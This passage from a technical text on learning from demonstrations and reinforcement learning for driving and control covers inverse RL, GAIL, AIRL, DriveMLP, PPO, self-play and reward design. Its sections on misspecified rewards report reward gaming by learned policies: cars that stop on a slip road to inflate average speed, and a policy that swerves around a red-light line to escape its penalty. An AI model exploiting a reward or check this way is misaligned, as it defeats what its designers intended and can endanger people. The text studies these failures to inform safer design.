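and therefore q = 3.8r. The recordings fix the ratio of the two prices at 3.8 and leave their scale open, since prices of 3.8 and 1 produce the same driving as prices of 38 and 10. Setting both prices to zero also "explains" the recordings, because every action is then optimal.

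The ratio is useful when the car changes. Suppose a new car drifts faster, with x_next = 2.1x + u. The copied rule, u = −1.0x, multiplies the offset by 1.1 at every step, so a car that starts 10 cm off centre is 26 cm off after ten steps. Minimising the recovered cost for the new dynamics gives a gain of about 1.86, which multiplies the offset by 0.24 at every step and brings the same car to within a millimetre of the centre in four steps. But this calculation needs the number 2.1, which can't be learned from recordings of the old car.

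### Rewards that the recordings cannot separate

The lane calculation worked because it allowed only costs of one simple form. With a freer choice, there is a further ambiguity called potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the learner gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so only the starting state's potential remains, and no policy can change that. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that shaping is the only additive change to the reward that preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping and positive rescaling together amount to multiplying the return by a positive number and adding a constant.

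In the lane example, take r = 1, no discount, and a potential of 5x², written as a cost. The shaped cost is

3.8x² + u² + 5x_next² − 5x² = 6(u + x)²,

after substituting 1.2x + u for x_next. The new cost is simply a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's action. It fits the recordings as well as the original cost does. On the new car, it is still zero when u = −x, so re-optimising it returns the old gain of 1.0 and the car drifts out of the lane. An engineer could infer this cost, find that it explains every demonstration, and end up with nothing better than a clone.

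Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the right policy under every set of dynamics being considered. The penalty 6(u + x)² is entangled because it has the old car's drift built into it.

The recovered cost also depends on how far ahead the demonstrator plans. The earlier short-sighted controller, which minimises x_next² + 0.2u² one step at a time, also steers the old car with a gain of exactly 1.0. On the new car its gain would be 1.75 instead of 1.86. Both gains are safe here, but nothing in the recordings favours either one.

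Watching the same demonstrator on both cars would resolve some of this ambiguity. A gain of 1.86 on the second car would rule out the imitation penalty and, if the recordings were precise enough, the short-sighted controller. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes how data from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues similarly for running several experiments. It also points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, since every behaviour is equally good under one.

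The other option is to add an assumption that picks one reward. Ng and Russell choose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation that selects one member of each family of shaped rewards. These rules make the answer unique, which helps with computation, but the demonstrator may have had a different reward in mind.

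### Matching features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a method that does not need the true reward. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as speed or the distance to the next car, with only the weights unknown.

A run's total reward is then the weighted sum of its feature totals. If the learner's average feature totals equal the demonstrator's, the learner earns the same average reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm repeatedly looks for weights under which the demonstrator outperforms the learner, and trains a new policy on them. It returns a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator, though it may never find the correct weights.

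The guarantee covers only the listed features. From an offset of half a metre, the lane demonstrator's values of x² add up to 0.26 over the run. A driver with a gain of 1.4 has exactly the same total, because the offset shrinks just as fast, although it switches sides at every step. If x² is the only feature, the two drivers match, even though the second driver's values of u² add up to 0.51 instead of 0.26. Adding u² to the feature list distinguishes them.

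A learner can match a demonstrator's average behaviour and still act dangerously. If a demonstrator always leaves cyclists one metre of room, a learner that leaves two metres half the time and none the other half has the same average clearance. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that when the demonstrator is imperfect, matching its feature averages requires a mixture of policies, and that many different mixtures match them.

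### Maximum entropy

To choose among these mixtures, Ziebart and colleagues take the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. For deterministic dynamics, the probability of a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where θ contains the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The learner adjusts θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the model's, so at the optimum the two match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. The method returns both a reward and a policy, which chooses its actions at random with the probabilities the reward implies.

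The zero reward is no longer a good explanation of consistent behaviour, because it would make all paths equally likely. The reward's scale also becomes meaningful. If the lane demonstrator's corrections have a random tremor of 10 cm, the best-fitting weights are about r = 8.3 and q = 32. With a tremor of 1 cm, both are a hundred times higher, because in this model less random corrections imply stronger preferences. Shaping, however, still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

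Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the model described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on 7,403 others, giving it the start and destination of each. Its most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for a model that picked the fastest route and 51% for the best alternative inference method. The experiment tested only route prediction and did not involve controlling a vehicle.

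For random dynamics, the original method uses an approximation that is unsuitable for risky decisions. It weights an action by the average of exp(reward) over the possible outcomes, so lucky outcomes count far too much. Suppose a driver can wait, with a reward of 0, or pull out into traffic, with an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10. The average reward of pulling out is −4, but the approximation gives it a weight of about 3.7 against 1 for waiting, and so predicts that the driver pulls out 79% of the time. Making the crash infinitely bad barely changes this figure, because almost all the weight comes from the lucky outcome, so the model cannot be used to explain a driver's caution by the risk of a crash.

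Ziebart and colleagues present the formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Maximum causal entropy, a later version, weights each action by the exponential of its expected future reward. It predicts that the driver pulls out about 2% of the time. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation at the time.

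Both versions can be slow. Each adjustment of the reward requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem to find out what behaviour the new reward would produce (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, skip the reward and train the policy directly. Their method, GAIL, compares how often the learner and the demonstrator end up taking each action in each state. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes this frequency, the occupancy measure, as

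ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

It is a discounted version of the state distribution d_π from the first section, with the action included.

A classifier D estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. Training is a contest over one quantity,

E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

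which the classifier tries to raise and the policy tries to lower. H is the policy's entropy, and λ sets how much randomness the policy keeps. The policy treats log D as its cost. If some state and action come up three times as often in the learner's runs as in the demonstrator's, the ideal classifier outputs 3/4 and the cost is −0.29. If they come up a third as often, it outputs 1/4 and the cost is −1.39, so the policy moves towards behaviour that it has been neglecting.

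With an ideal classifier, this contest minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance between distributions that is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) connects this to the earlier methods by noting that inferring a cost, with a suitable penalty on complicated costs, and then training a policy on it leads to the same matching problem.

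GAIL returns a policy but no reward function. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the classifier outputs one half everywhere, so it does not favour any action. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

### Getting a reward out of the classifier

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), gives the classifier a particular form so that a reward can be read off at the end. Here the output is the probability that the data came from the demonstrator:

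D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the learner's known probability of taking the action. When training succeeds, f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probability. For the lane demonstrator with a 10 cm tremor, f is −50(u + x)² plus a constant. This is the imitation penalty again, and it is useless on the new car.

To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts,

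f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and let g depend only on the state. The second part can then absorb the shaping. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant". After inferring a reward from a healthy ant running forwards, they shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

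| Method | Reward with the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL policy, transferred unchanged | −58.8 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward, retrained | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

The comparison with GAIL is a little unfair, because the AIRL policy could practise with the disabled body and the GAIL policy could not. The point of having a reward, though, is to allow such practice. But training on the inferred reward produced less than half the score of training on the true reward, which is a large gap if the reward is supposed to carry over to a damaged aircraft.

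When the body was unchanged, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on four standard tasks, but AIRL performed worse when restricted to a state-only reward. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the restriction lowered its score from 1,840 to 892, compared with the demonstrator's 1,811.

In the lane example, if cost depended only on the offset, steering would carry no penalty and the best driver would return to the centre in one step, with a gain of 1.2. No such cost can explain a demonstrator who corrects more gently. Costs for fuel, drug doses or passenger comfort also depend on the action, so Fu and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to them.

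Adversarial training can also be unstable, according to Stanford course slides on reward learning. The slides explain that a policy can learn to exploit a classifier that is trained once and then fixed. Updating the classifier throughout training closes these loopholes, but the reward then keeps changing while the policy learns from it. If the classifier improves much faster than the policy, it rejects everything the policy does with near certainty, and small improvements in the policy barely change the reward.

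### Why the learner has to act

Methods that match occupancy measures score the learner on the states it reaches itself, so they are much less exposed to covariate shift than behaviour cloning. For example, when the sluggish lane clone drives, its runs contain 20 cm offsets that never occur in the recordings, so the classifier easily identifies them as the learner's. Reinforcement learning then favours earlier corrections that keep the car away from such offsets. Unlike in DAgger, nobody supplies the correct action at 20 cm, so the learner has to find it by trial and error.

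Methods that recover a reward can get a similar benefit from known dynamics. For any positive weights q and r, the best gain for the old lane car lies between 0.37 and 1.2, and every gain in this range brings the car back to the centre. Noisy recordings can still lead to the wrong ratio of q to r, but they cannot lead to a controller that lets the car drift away, which sometimes happened with plain cloning.

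A learner that has only the recordings gets neither benefit. It cannot observe which states its own policy reaches, and the recordings may not contain enough information to predict them. Suppose it tries to learn the dynamics in the form x_next = ax + bu. The demonstrator always chose u = −x, so the recordings show only x_next = 0.2x, which fits any a and b with a − b = 0.2. The true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, fit, but so do a = 0.2 and b = 0, which describe a car that returns to the centre by itself and whose steering wheel has no effect. A learner that used this second model would calculate that the best action is to do nothing.

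Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound therefore applies here too. New trials avoid this bound but carry the same risk as in DAgger, so most of this work takes place in simulation.

### Mistaking errors for preferences

All of these methods need a model of how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to the reward. Early inverse reinforcement learning assumes perfect behaviour. Maximum-entropy methods allow errors, but assume that they are random and that errors that lose more reward are less likely. Human errors are often systematic, and the inferred reward then reflects them as if they were preferences.

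A tired driver might, for example, steer the lane car with a gain of 0.5. The ratio of penalty weights that makes this gain optimal is 0.11, about a thirty-third of the demonstrator's 3.8, so the inferred weights describe a driver who hardly cares about staying in the lane. No pair of positive weights makes the overcorrecting driver's gain of 1.4 optimal. This case is less dangerous because the poor fit is visible, whereas the tired driver's recordings fit the wrong weights exactly.

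More data of the same kind would not reveal the driver's fatigue. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. A driver who perfectly minimises a cost behaves exactly like one who wants to maximise it and gets every decision wrong. Preferring the simpler explanation does not distinguish the two, because reversing both the goal and the competence makes the description barely longer. A model of human error therefore needs evidence beyond the behaviour itself, such as laboratory measurements of reaction times or the demonstrators' own accounts.

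### Inferring constraints

A reward lets gains on one objective offset losses on another. If it is a weighted sum of travel time and clearance from cyclists, a large enough saving in time justifies passing a cyclist too closely. Many safety requirements do not allow this trade-off, and for these a constraint, a set of forbidden states or actions, is closer to what engineers need. Constraint inference starts with a known or assumed reward and looks for prohibitions that would explain why demonstrators avoided states or actions that the reward favours.

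The maximum-entropy formula can be used to test whether drivers are following a rule that the reward leaves out. Suppose the reward predicts that a fifth of drivers will take a short cut past a school, but none of 50 recorded trips uses it. Without a rule against the short cut, the probability of this is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. Forbidding the short cut removes those paths from Z(θ) and makes the recordings about 70,000 times as likely, which is strong evidence for a rule. If the reward predicts the short cut on only 1% of trips, there is a 61% chance that all 50 drivers would avoid it without a rule, so the recordings hardly support one.

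Demonstrations therefore reveal a constraint only where the reward would otherwise lead the demonstrator to violate it. Suppose there is a kerb 1.5 metres from the lane centre. The lane demonstrator starts within half a metre of the centre and always moves towards it, exactly as the cost alone predicts, so no number of these recordings would reveal the kerb. This is a serious weakness, because careful demonstrators rarely go near the worst hazards.

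A limit on steering is easier to detect. If the recorded correction is exactly 30 cm at offsets of 40, 50 and 60 cm, a quadratic cost cannot explain it, because under that cost the correction would grow with the offset. But the recordings would not show whether the car was unable to steer harder or the driver was keeping the passengers comfortable, and a limit set for comfort should not apply in an emergency.

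Inference can also produce rules that the demonstrators were not following. The drivers may have avoided the street by the school because of roadworks, rather than a rule against driving there. Obeying an imaginary rule usually just wastes some time, but missing a real one can kill someone, so engineers have good reason to write down the limits they already know and add inferred ones to them.

### DriveMLP

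The driving planner DriveMLP shows how far a learner can get with a simple fixed reward in place of an inferred one. Canevaro and colleagues reward it for staying close to a recorded human drive. At each step, the position part of the reward is

exp(−δ / 3κ),

where δ is the distance to the human's recorded position at the same moment and κ is how far the human moved in the last step. A car that is behind by one step's travel gets 0.72 instead of 1. A similar term for speed makes up 30% of the total. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then trains a small network of 2.3 million parameters for 100 million simulated steps, while the other cars replay their recorded paths.

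This reward handles the obstacle from the section on behaviour cloning better than squared error does. Suppose half the recordings pass it at −1 and half at +1, and let z be one metre divided by 3κ. Always passing on the same side earns (1 + exp(−2z))/2 on average. Driving down the middle earns exp(−z), which is always less, and the collision also ends the run with a penalty.

Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network in four ways and tested each version on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of real driving. In nuPlan's reactive test, other cars respond to the planner by following simple rules.

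| Training method | Score, recorded traffic | Score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 |
| AIRL | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| Cloning combined with reinforcement learning | 77.19 | 78.05 |
| DriveMLP | 90.38 | 86.51 |

AIRL was the hardest of these methods to scale up because it remained unstable even after the researchers added two techniques that usually stabilize adversarial training. On a much simpler highway simulator, it came close to DriveMLP but needed three times as many training steps. AIRL crashed or left the road in 9.3% of these runs, compared with 7.3% for DriveMLP and 48.7% for plain cloning.

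The 54-point advantage over cloning in reactive traffic overstates the difference between the methods at their best, because the cloned network had none of the refinements that developers normally add. Flow Planner, the best previous imitation planner in the comparison, scored 83.31, only 3.2 points behind DriveMLP, although DriveMLP also runs about 15 times faster. A test with random errors added to the steering and acceleration showed DriveMLP's robustness more clearly. At a substantial noise level, its reactive score stayed above 82, while Diffusion Planner, which had trained on artificially shifted starting positions, fell to nearly 40.

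Training with this reward produces a policy but does not show what the human wanted. Like the penalty 6(u + x)², the reward measures distance from one demonstrator's behaviour under one set of circumstances. Canevaro and colleagues point out that the reward would not be well defined if the other cars reacted during training, because the recorded path might no longer be the right one to follow.

DriveMLP's training uses hand-written safety limits. A run ends with a penalty if the car leaves the road, hits something or departs too far from the human's speed. Removing the off-road rule lowered the reactive score from 86.51 to 78.67, and removing the collision rule lowered it to 79.14, so closeness to the human path did not fully replace either rule. The planner also gives little weight to later penalties. Its discount factor is 0.7 per one-second decision, so a penalty ten seconds ahead counts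 for less than 3% of an immediate one. Canevaro and colleagues illustrate failures in which the car overshoots turns, brakes late or misses gaps in traffic. They have tested the planner only in simulation, where it receives the positions of other road users directly instead of detecting them with cameras.

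## What reinforcement learning optimises and where it fails

DriveMLP learned by trial and error, but its reward measured how close the car stayed to a recorded human. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the recording. A designer can instead reward the outcomes that matter, such as reaching the destination without a collision, and the policy learns by trial and error to increase its reward. Driving policies trained this way have covered billions of simulated kilometres without seeing a human drive, and another policy trained with reinforcement learning beat champion pilots in real drone races. But a policy can only be as good as the reward and the simulator it trained with, and it has to make mistakes to learn.

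### One round of training

PPO, the algorithm that trained DriveMLP, repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. The current policy acts in many copies of the simulator at once. It draws each action from a probability distribution, so it keeps trying slightly different actions in similar states.
2. The program records each state, action, reward and next state.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates V(s), the total reward that the policy will collect from state s onwards. The program uses this estimate to judge each action.
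4. An optimiser makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The program then discards the data, because they describe the old policy, and starts again.

The judgement in the third step is called the advantage. In its simplest form it is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward just received plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the old one.

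Suppose the lane car has a cost of 0.1x² + u², no discount, and a current gain of 0.4. From half a metre off centre, the policy's usual correction is 20 cm and its expected total cost is 0.181. If the random draw gives a correction of 25 cm instead, the cost is 0.088 now and 0.088 later, so the advantage is about +0.005. A correction of 15 cm gives a cost of 0.048 now and 0.146 later, for an advantage of −0.013. The update therefore shifts the policy towards stronger corrections. Over many updates, the gain approaches 0.49, the best value for this cost.

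One batch of trials is a noisy guide, so PPO limits how far each update can go. If ρ is the new probability of a recorded action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the optimiser gains nothing more from a good action once it is 20% more likely, or from a bad action once it is 20% less likely. An update that makes a bad action more likely still counts against it in full. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, add two terms to this formula for their driving policy, one that trains the critic and one that rewards randomness so that the policy doesn't stop exploring too early.

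### What training recovers

At best, this procedure finds a policy that is optimal for the written reward in the training environment. It can fall short because each update searches only near the current policy. It also maximises an average, so situations that are very rare in training hardly affect the result.

Reinforcement learning can train a policy in states that no demonstrator visited because the reward gives a score in any state. Early policies drive badly and end up in many different positions on the road, which gives later ones practice in recovering. The simulator still has to produce enough variety. In tests among rule-based traffic, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports at-fault collision rates of 42.8% for policies trained on 10 maps, 5.8% for 1,000 maps and 3.2% for 10,000.

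The learned policy can also surpass any demonstrator, since the objective doesn't refer to one, but whether it drives better depends on how the reward defines good driving. If the reward didn't penalise steering, for example, the lane policy would learn to return to the centre in one step, which is faster than the demonstrator. With a steering penalty inferred from the demonstrator, reinforcement learning would only reproduce the demonstrator's gain of 1.0.

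### Self-play driving in simulation

In self-play, one policy controls every road user in the simulation, so the traffic improves along with the learner. Gigaflow, built at Apple, is the best-known example in driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, placed up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at random on eight synthetic maps and gave each one a destination. A single network with six million parameters controlled all of them.

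The reward had terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and in lane, comfort, and stopping at red lights. The program drew random weights for these terms for each road user, and gave the policy that user's weights but not the others'. As a result, some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic, and the other road users had to deal with them.

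Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million km, the total was under $8,000. Most samples came from uneventful driving and had an advantage close to zero, so the program discarded up to 80% of the samples and trained on the rest. Filtering the samples this way is a practical response to the shortage of informative events that Liu and Feng described.

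The policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios taken from real recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. They blamed the rest on the benchmark's traffic or on scenarios that began in a collision. These judgements would be more convincing if an outside reviewer had made them.

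In a simulated test by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, against about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The two figures are hard to compare because, for this test, the researchers set every road user to prioritise safety, reduced the random disturbances and let the policy act more often. The policy was also driving among copies of itself, and the simulator gave it the positions of nearby road users.

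Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a system similar to Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy it. On three sets of CARLA routes, their policies scored between 17 and 30, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. Their networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, and the better one trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. They also changed the map, the rewards and the network design, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

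It isn't clear that self-play is essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that trains as the only learner in mixed traffic with self-play versions that also control up to ten other vehicles. Their average scores were comparable, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Self-play may matter more where there is no good model of other drivers.

### From simulated positions to camera images

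Gigaflow's policy takes positions and speeds as input, but a real car would have to work these out from its sensors. Training a camera-based policy by trial and error takes a lot of computation because each of the billions of steps requires an image and a pass through a large network. Two systems from 2026 avoid this by learning to drive before they learn to interpret camera images.

Xiong and colleagues trained a policy on positions for 2.4 billion simulated km. They then froze the part that chooses actions and trained an image network to produce the internal features that part takes as input, using 1.83 million camera frames paired with descriptions of the same scenes. They never used the recorded human path as a training target. On the HUGSIM simulator, they report an overall score that matches or exceeds those of earlier camera-based methods.

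In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) drew the simulated world as simple boxes and strips, which is fast enough for training. They first trained a policy on positions using reinforcement learning. This policy then taught an image-based learner through DAgger, with the learner controlling every car in the scene. For a small test network, this method reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning on the images. Finally, they adapted the image network to real camera pictures.

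| Planner | Human paths used as targets? | HUGSIM score | Score on the hardest scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, one planned path | Yes | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Self-play, one planned path | No | 33.2 | 24.6 |
| Clone, 64 candidate paths | Yes | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| The same clone with recovery data | Yes | 38.1 | 25.8 |
| Self-play, 64 candidate paths | No | 38.5 | 21.6 |

Self-play clearly beat the plain clone that plans a single path, but its advantage over the strongest clone is too small to mean much. On the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, self-play did worse than the plain clone. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the plain clone's habit of driving fast, which let it outrun the other cars, while the self-play policy yielded and got stuck. The self-play policy's collisions were gentler, though, at an average speed of 1.95 metres per second compared with 5.27 for the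 plain clone.

The box world has no debris, bad weather or unusual obstacles, so a policy trained in it cannot learn to respond to them. All of these driving results come from simulators or recorded data.

### Results on real hardware

Drone racing tests reinforcement learning against skilled humans. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a policy called Swift with PPO in simulation. The reward favoured progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view, and penalised crashes. They then used a small amount of real flight data to model the simulator's errors and continued training with those errors included.

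Swift raced three human champions through a course of seven gates, won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time. It reacted faster than the pilots and used motion-sensor data that they did not have. It lost eight races through collisions with a gate or the opponent. Crashing in about a third of races is acceptable in a sport where only the fastest time counts, but it would rule out using the same policy to carry anything valuable. The races took place on a familiar course under controlled lighting.

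A fusion experiment is closer to industrial control. A tokamak holds a ring of hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and some plasma shapes are unstable without constant correction. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a physics simulator and ran them on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policies set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second. They held the plasma in several configurations, including one with two separate plasmas.

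A conventional controller started each plasma before the learned policy took over. During training, the researchers varied the physical quantities they knew poorly and penalised the policy for entering conditions that the simulator models badly. The experiment shows that a policy trained in a good simulator can work directly on demanding hardware. But TCV is a research tokamak that runs for a few seconds at a time, and its operators can accept a lost plasma. A power plant would need evidence about rare failures over months of operation.

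### Misspecified rewards

Even a perfect optimiser only maximises the reward someone has written down. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 published driving studies, ten of them in detail. For nine of these ten, they could calculate the total rewards of two trips, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher total.

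They then asked how often a car could crash before its reward would favour staying parked. If p is the fraction of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward of a trip. Suppose a successful 1 km trip earns 1, parking earns 0, and a crash halfway earns −9. The two sides are equal at p = 0.9, or nine successes for every crash, which is one crash per 9.5 km. To demand the American average of 829,000 km per reported crash, a crash would have to cost about 829,000 times as much as a successful trip earns.

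Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine reward functions for driving would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply.

Raising the crash penalty is one fix, but a policy that crashes constantly early in training may then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

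A small collision penalty doesn't always produce a reckless policy. At the strictest setting that Sisask and colleagues use, a trip with eight waypoints earns 2 and a collision at 10 metres per second loses 2, ignoring some small terms. On these figures, driving scores higher than parking as long as fewer than two trips in three end in a crash halfway. Yet their better policy had collisions in only 2.2% of Waymax scenarios, because avoiding a crash usually takes little extra time. A small penalty causes problems when the safe action takes much longer than the risky one.

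Another common flaw in the published reward functions is rewarding behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, instead of rewarding good outcomes. Knox and colleagues found this in 13 of the 19 studies. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, can guide learning without changing the best policy, but of the eight studies with this flaw that they examined in detail, none mentioned such a guarantee. All eight groups that described how they designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. This tuning can hide a flaw until the car meets a situation that the tests left out.

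### When better optimisation makes things worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when a more capable learner optimises a flawed reward. They used nine proxy rewards that differed from the true objective, across four simulated tasks, and varied the learner's capability, including its network size. With five of the nine proxies, more capable learners scored about the same or higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective. In four of these cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

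In one task, the learned policy controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average journey time with little acceleration, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged into the traffic and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged, which can raise the average speed. For example, suppose 20 cars are driving at 25 metres per second and merging would slow everyone to 22. If the learner's car stays on the slip road, the average over all 21 cars is 23.8, but that car never completes its journey.

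The glucose task used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy measured the health risk from badly controlled blood sugar, while the true objective was the expected cost of treatment, including emergency visits. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. At Pan and colleagues' prices of $1,350 per visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Many patients and doctors would prefer the proxy to the true objective. The result shows a conflict between health and cost, but it does not show that the policy harmed the patient.

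A proxy can fail even if it usually agrees with the true objective. In most of the tasks, the two were positively correlated, both early in training and at the end. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector scored close to chance on at least one task. Four of the nine proxies caused no such drop in the true objective, and the researchers chose the flaws deliberately, so the experiments don't show how common the problem is.

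Sisask and colleagues found that their driving policy had learned an unplanned way to avoid the penalty for running red lights. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises the policy for crossing it. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the line and drove through on red without a penalty. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike their simulator, also penalises a car that has passed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes.

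The cars also developed their own right-of-way rules. In 63 tests, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the line changed the behaviour in only one test. This behaviour can be safe when both cars run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to stop. At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for only 39% of people waiting to cross.

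Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for being inside the junction on red, which would close the loophole. Giving way is harder to express as a reward, and they have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way. They suggest adding human data, an approach covered in a later section with other mixed methods.

### Harm during training

Suppose an untrained policy for the lane car only adds a random correction of about 10 cm at every step. The drift magnifies these errors, and after 13 steps the car is typically about 1.6 metres off centre. If the car can correct by at most 30 cm per step, it can no longer recover.

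The amount of practice reinforcement learning needs is also a problem. In one of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' tests, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Early policies left their lanes and crashed, and all the cars got through reliably only after roughly 90 million km of training. Even at the average American driver's crash rate, driving that distance on real roads would involve more than 100 police-reported crashes.

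Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the rest of the reward. The engineer defines a cost c(s, a), for example 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and sets a limit d on its expected total:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

Here J(π) is the expected return, written as a reward to maximise. A common way to solve this is to maximise

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

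while adjusting the weight λ after each round. If the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises, and if it stays below, λ falls, but never below zero. The engineer can therefore state an acceptable rate of collisions and leave the size of the penalty to the algorithm, which avoids some of the guesswork that Knox and colleagues criticise.

The limit applies to an average, so individual runs can violate it. With no discount and a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip, a policy is allowed 100 collisions in 10,000 trips. These could be spread evenly or all occur on the one trip in a hundred that passes a particular school. If taking risks saves time, the best policy will usually use the whole allowance.

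Setting d to zero would in theory forbid every violation, because costs that are never negative average zero only if they are all zero. But trials can't confirm that a policy never violates the constraint, because a run of tests without a failure only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as with the Sizewell B reactor. The constraint also doesn't protect the machine while it learns, since λ rises only after violations have happened. Preventing a particular unsafe action requires checking it when the machine is about to act, as a safety filter does.

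### The simulator gap

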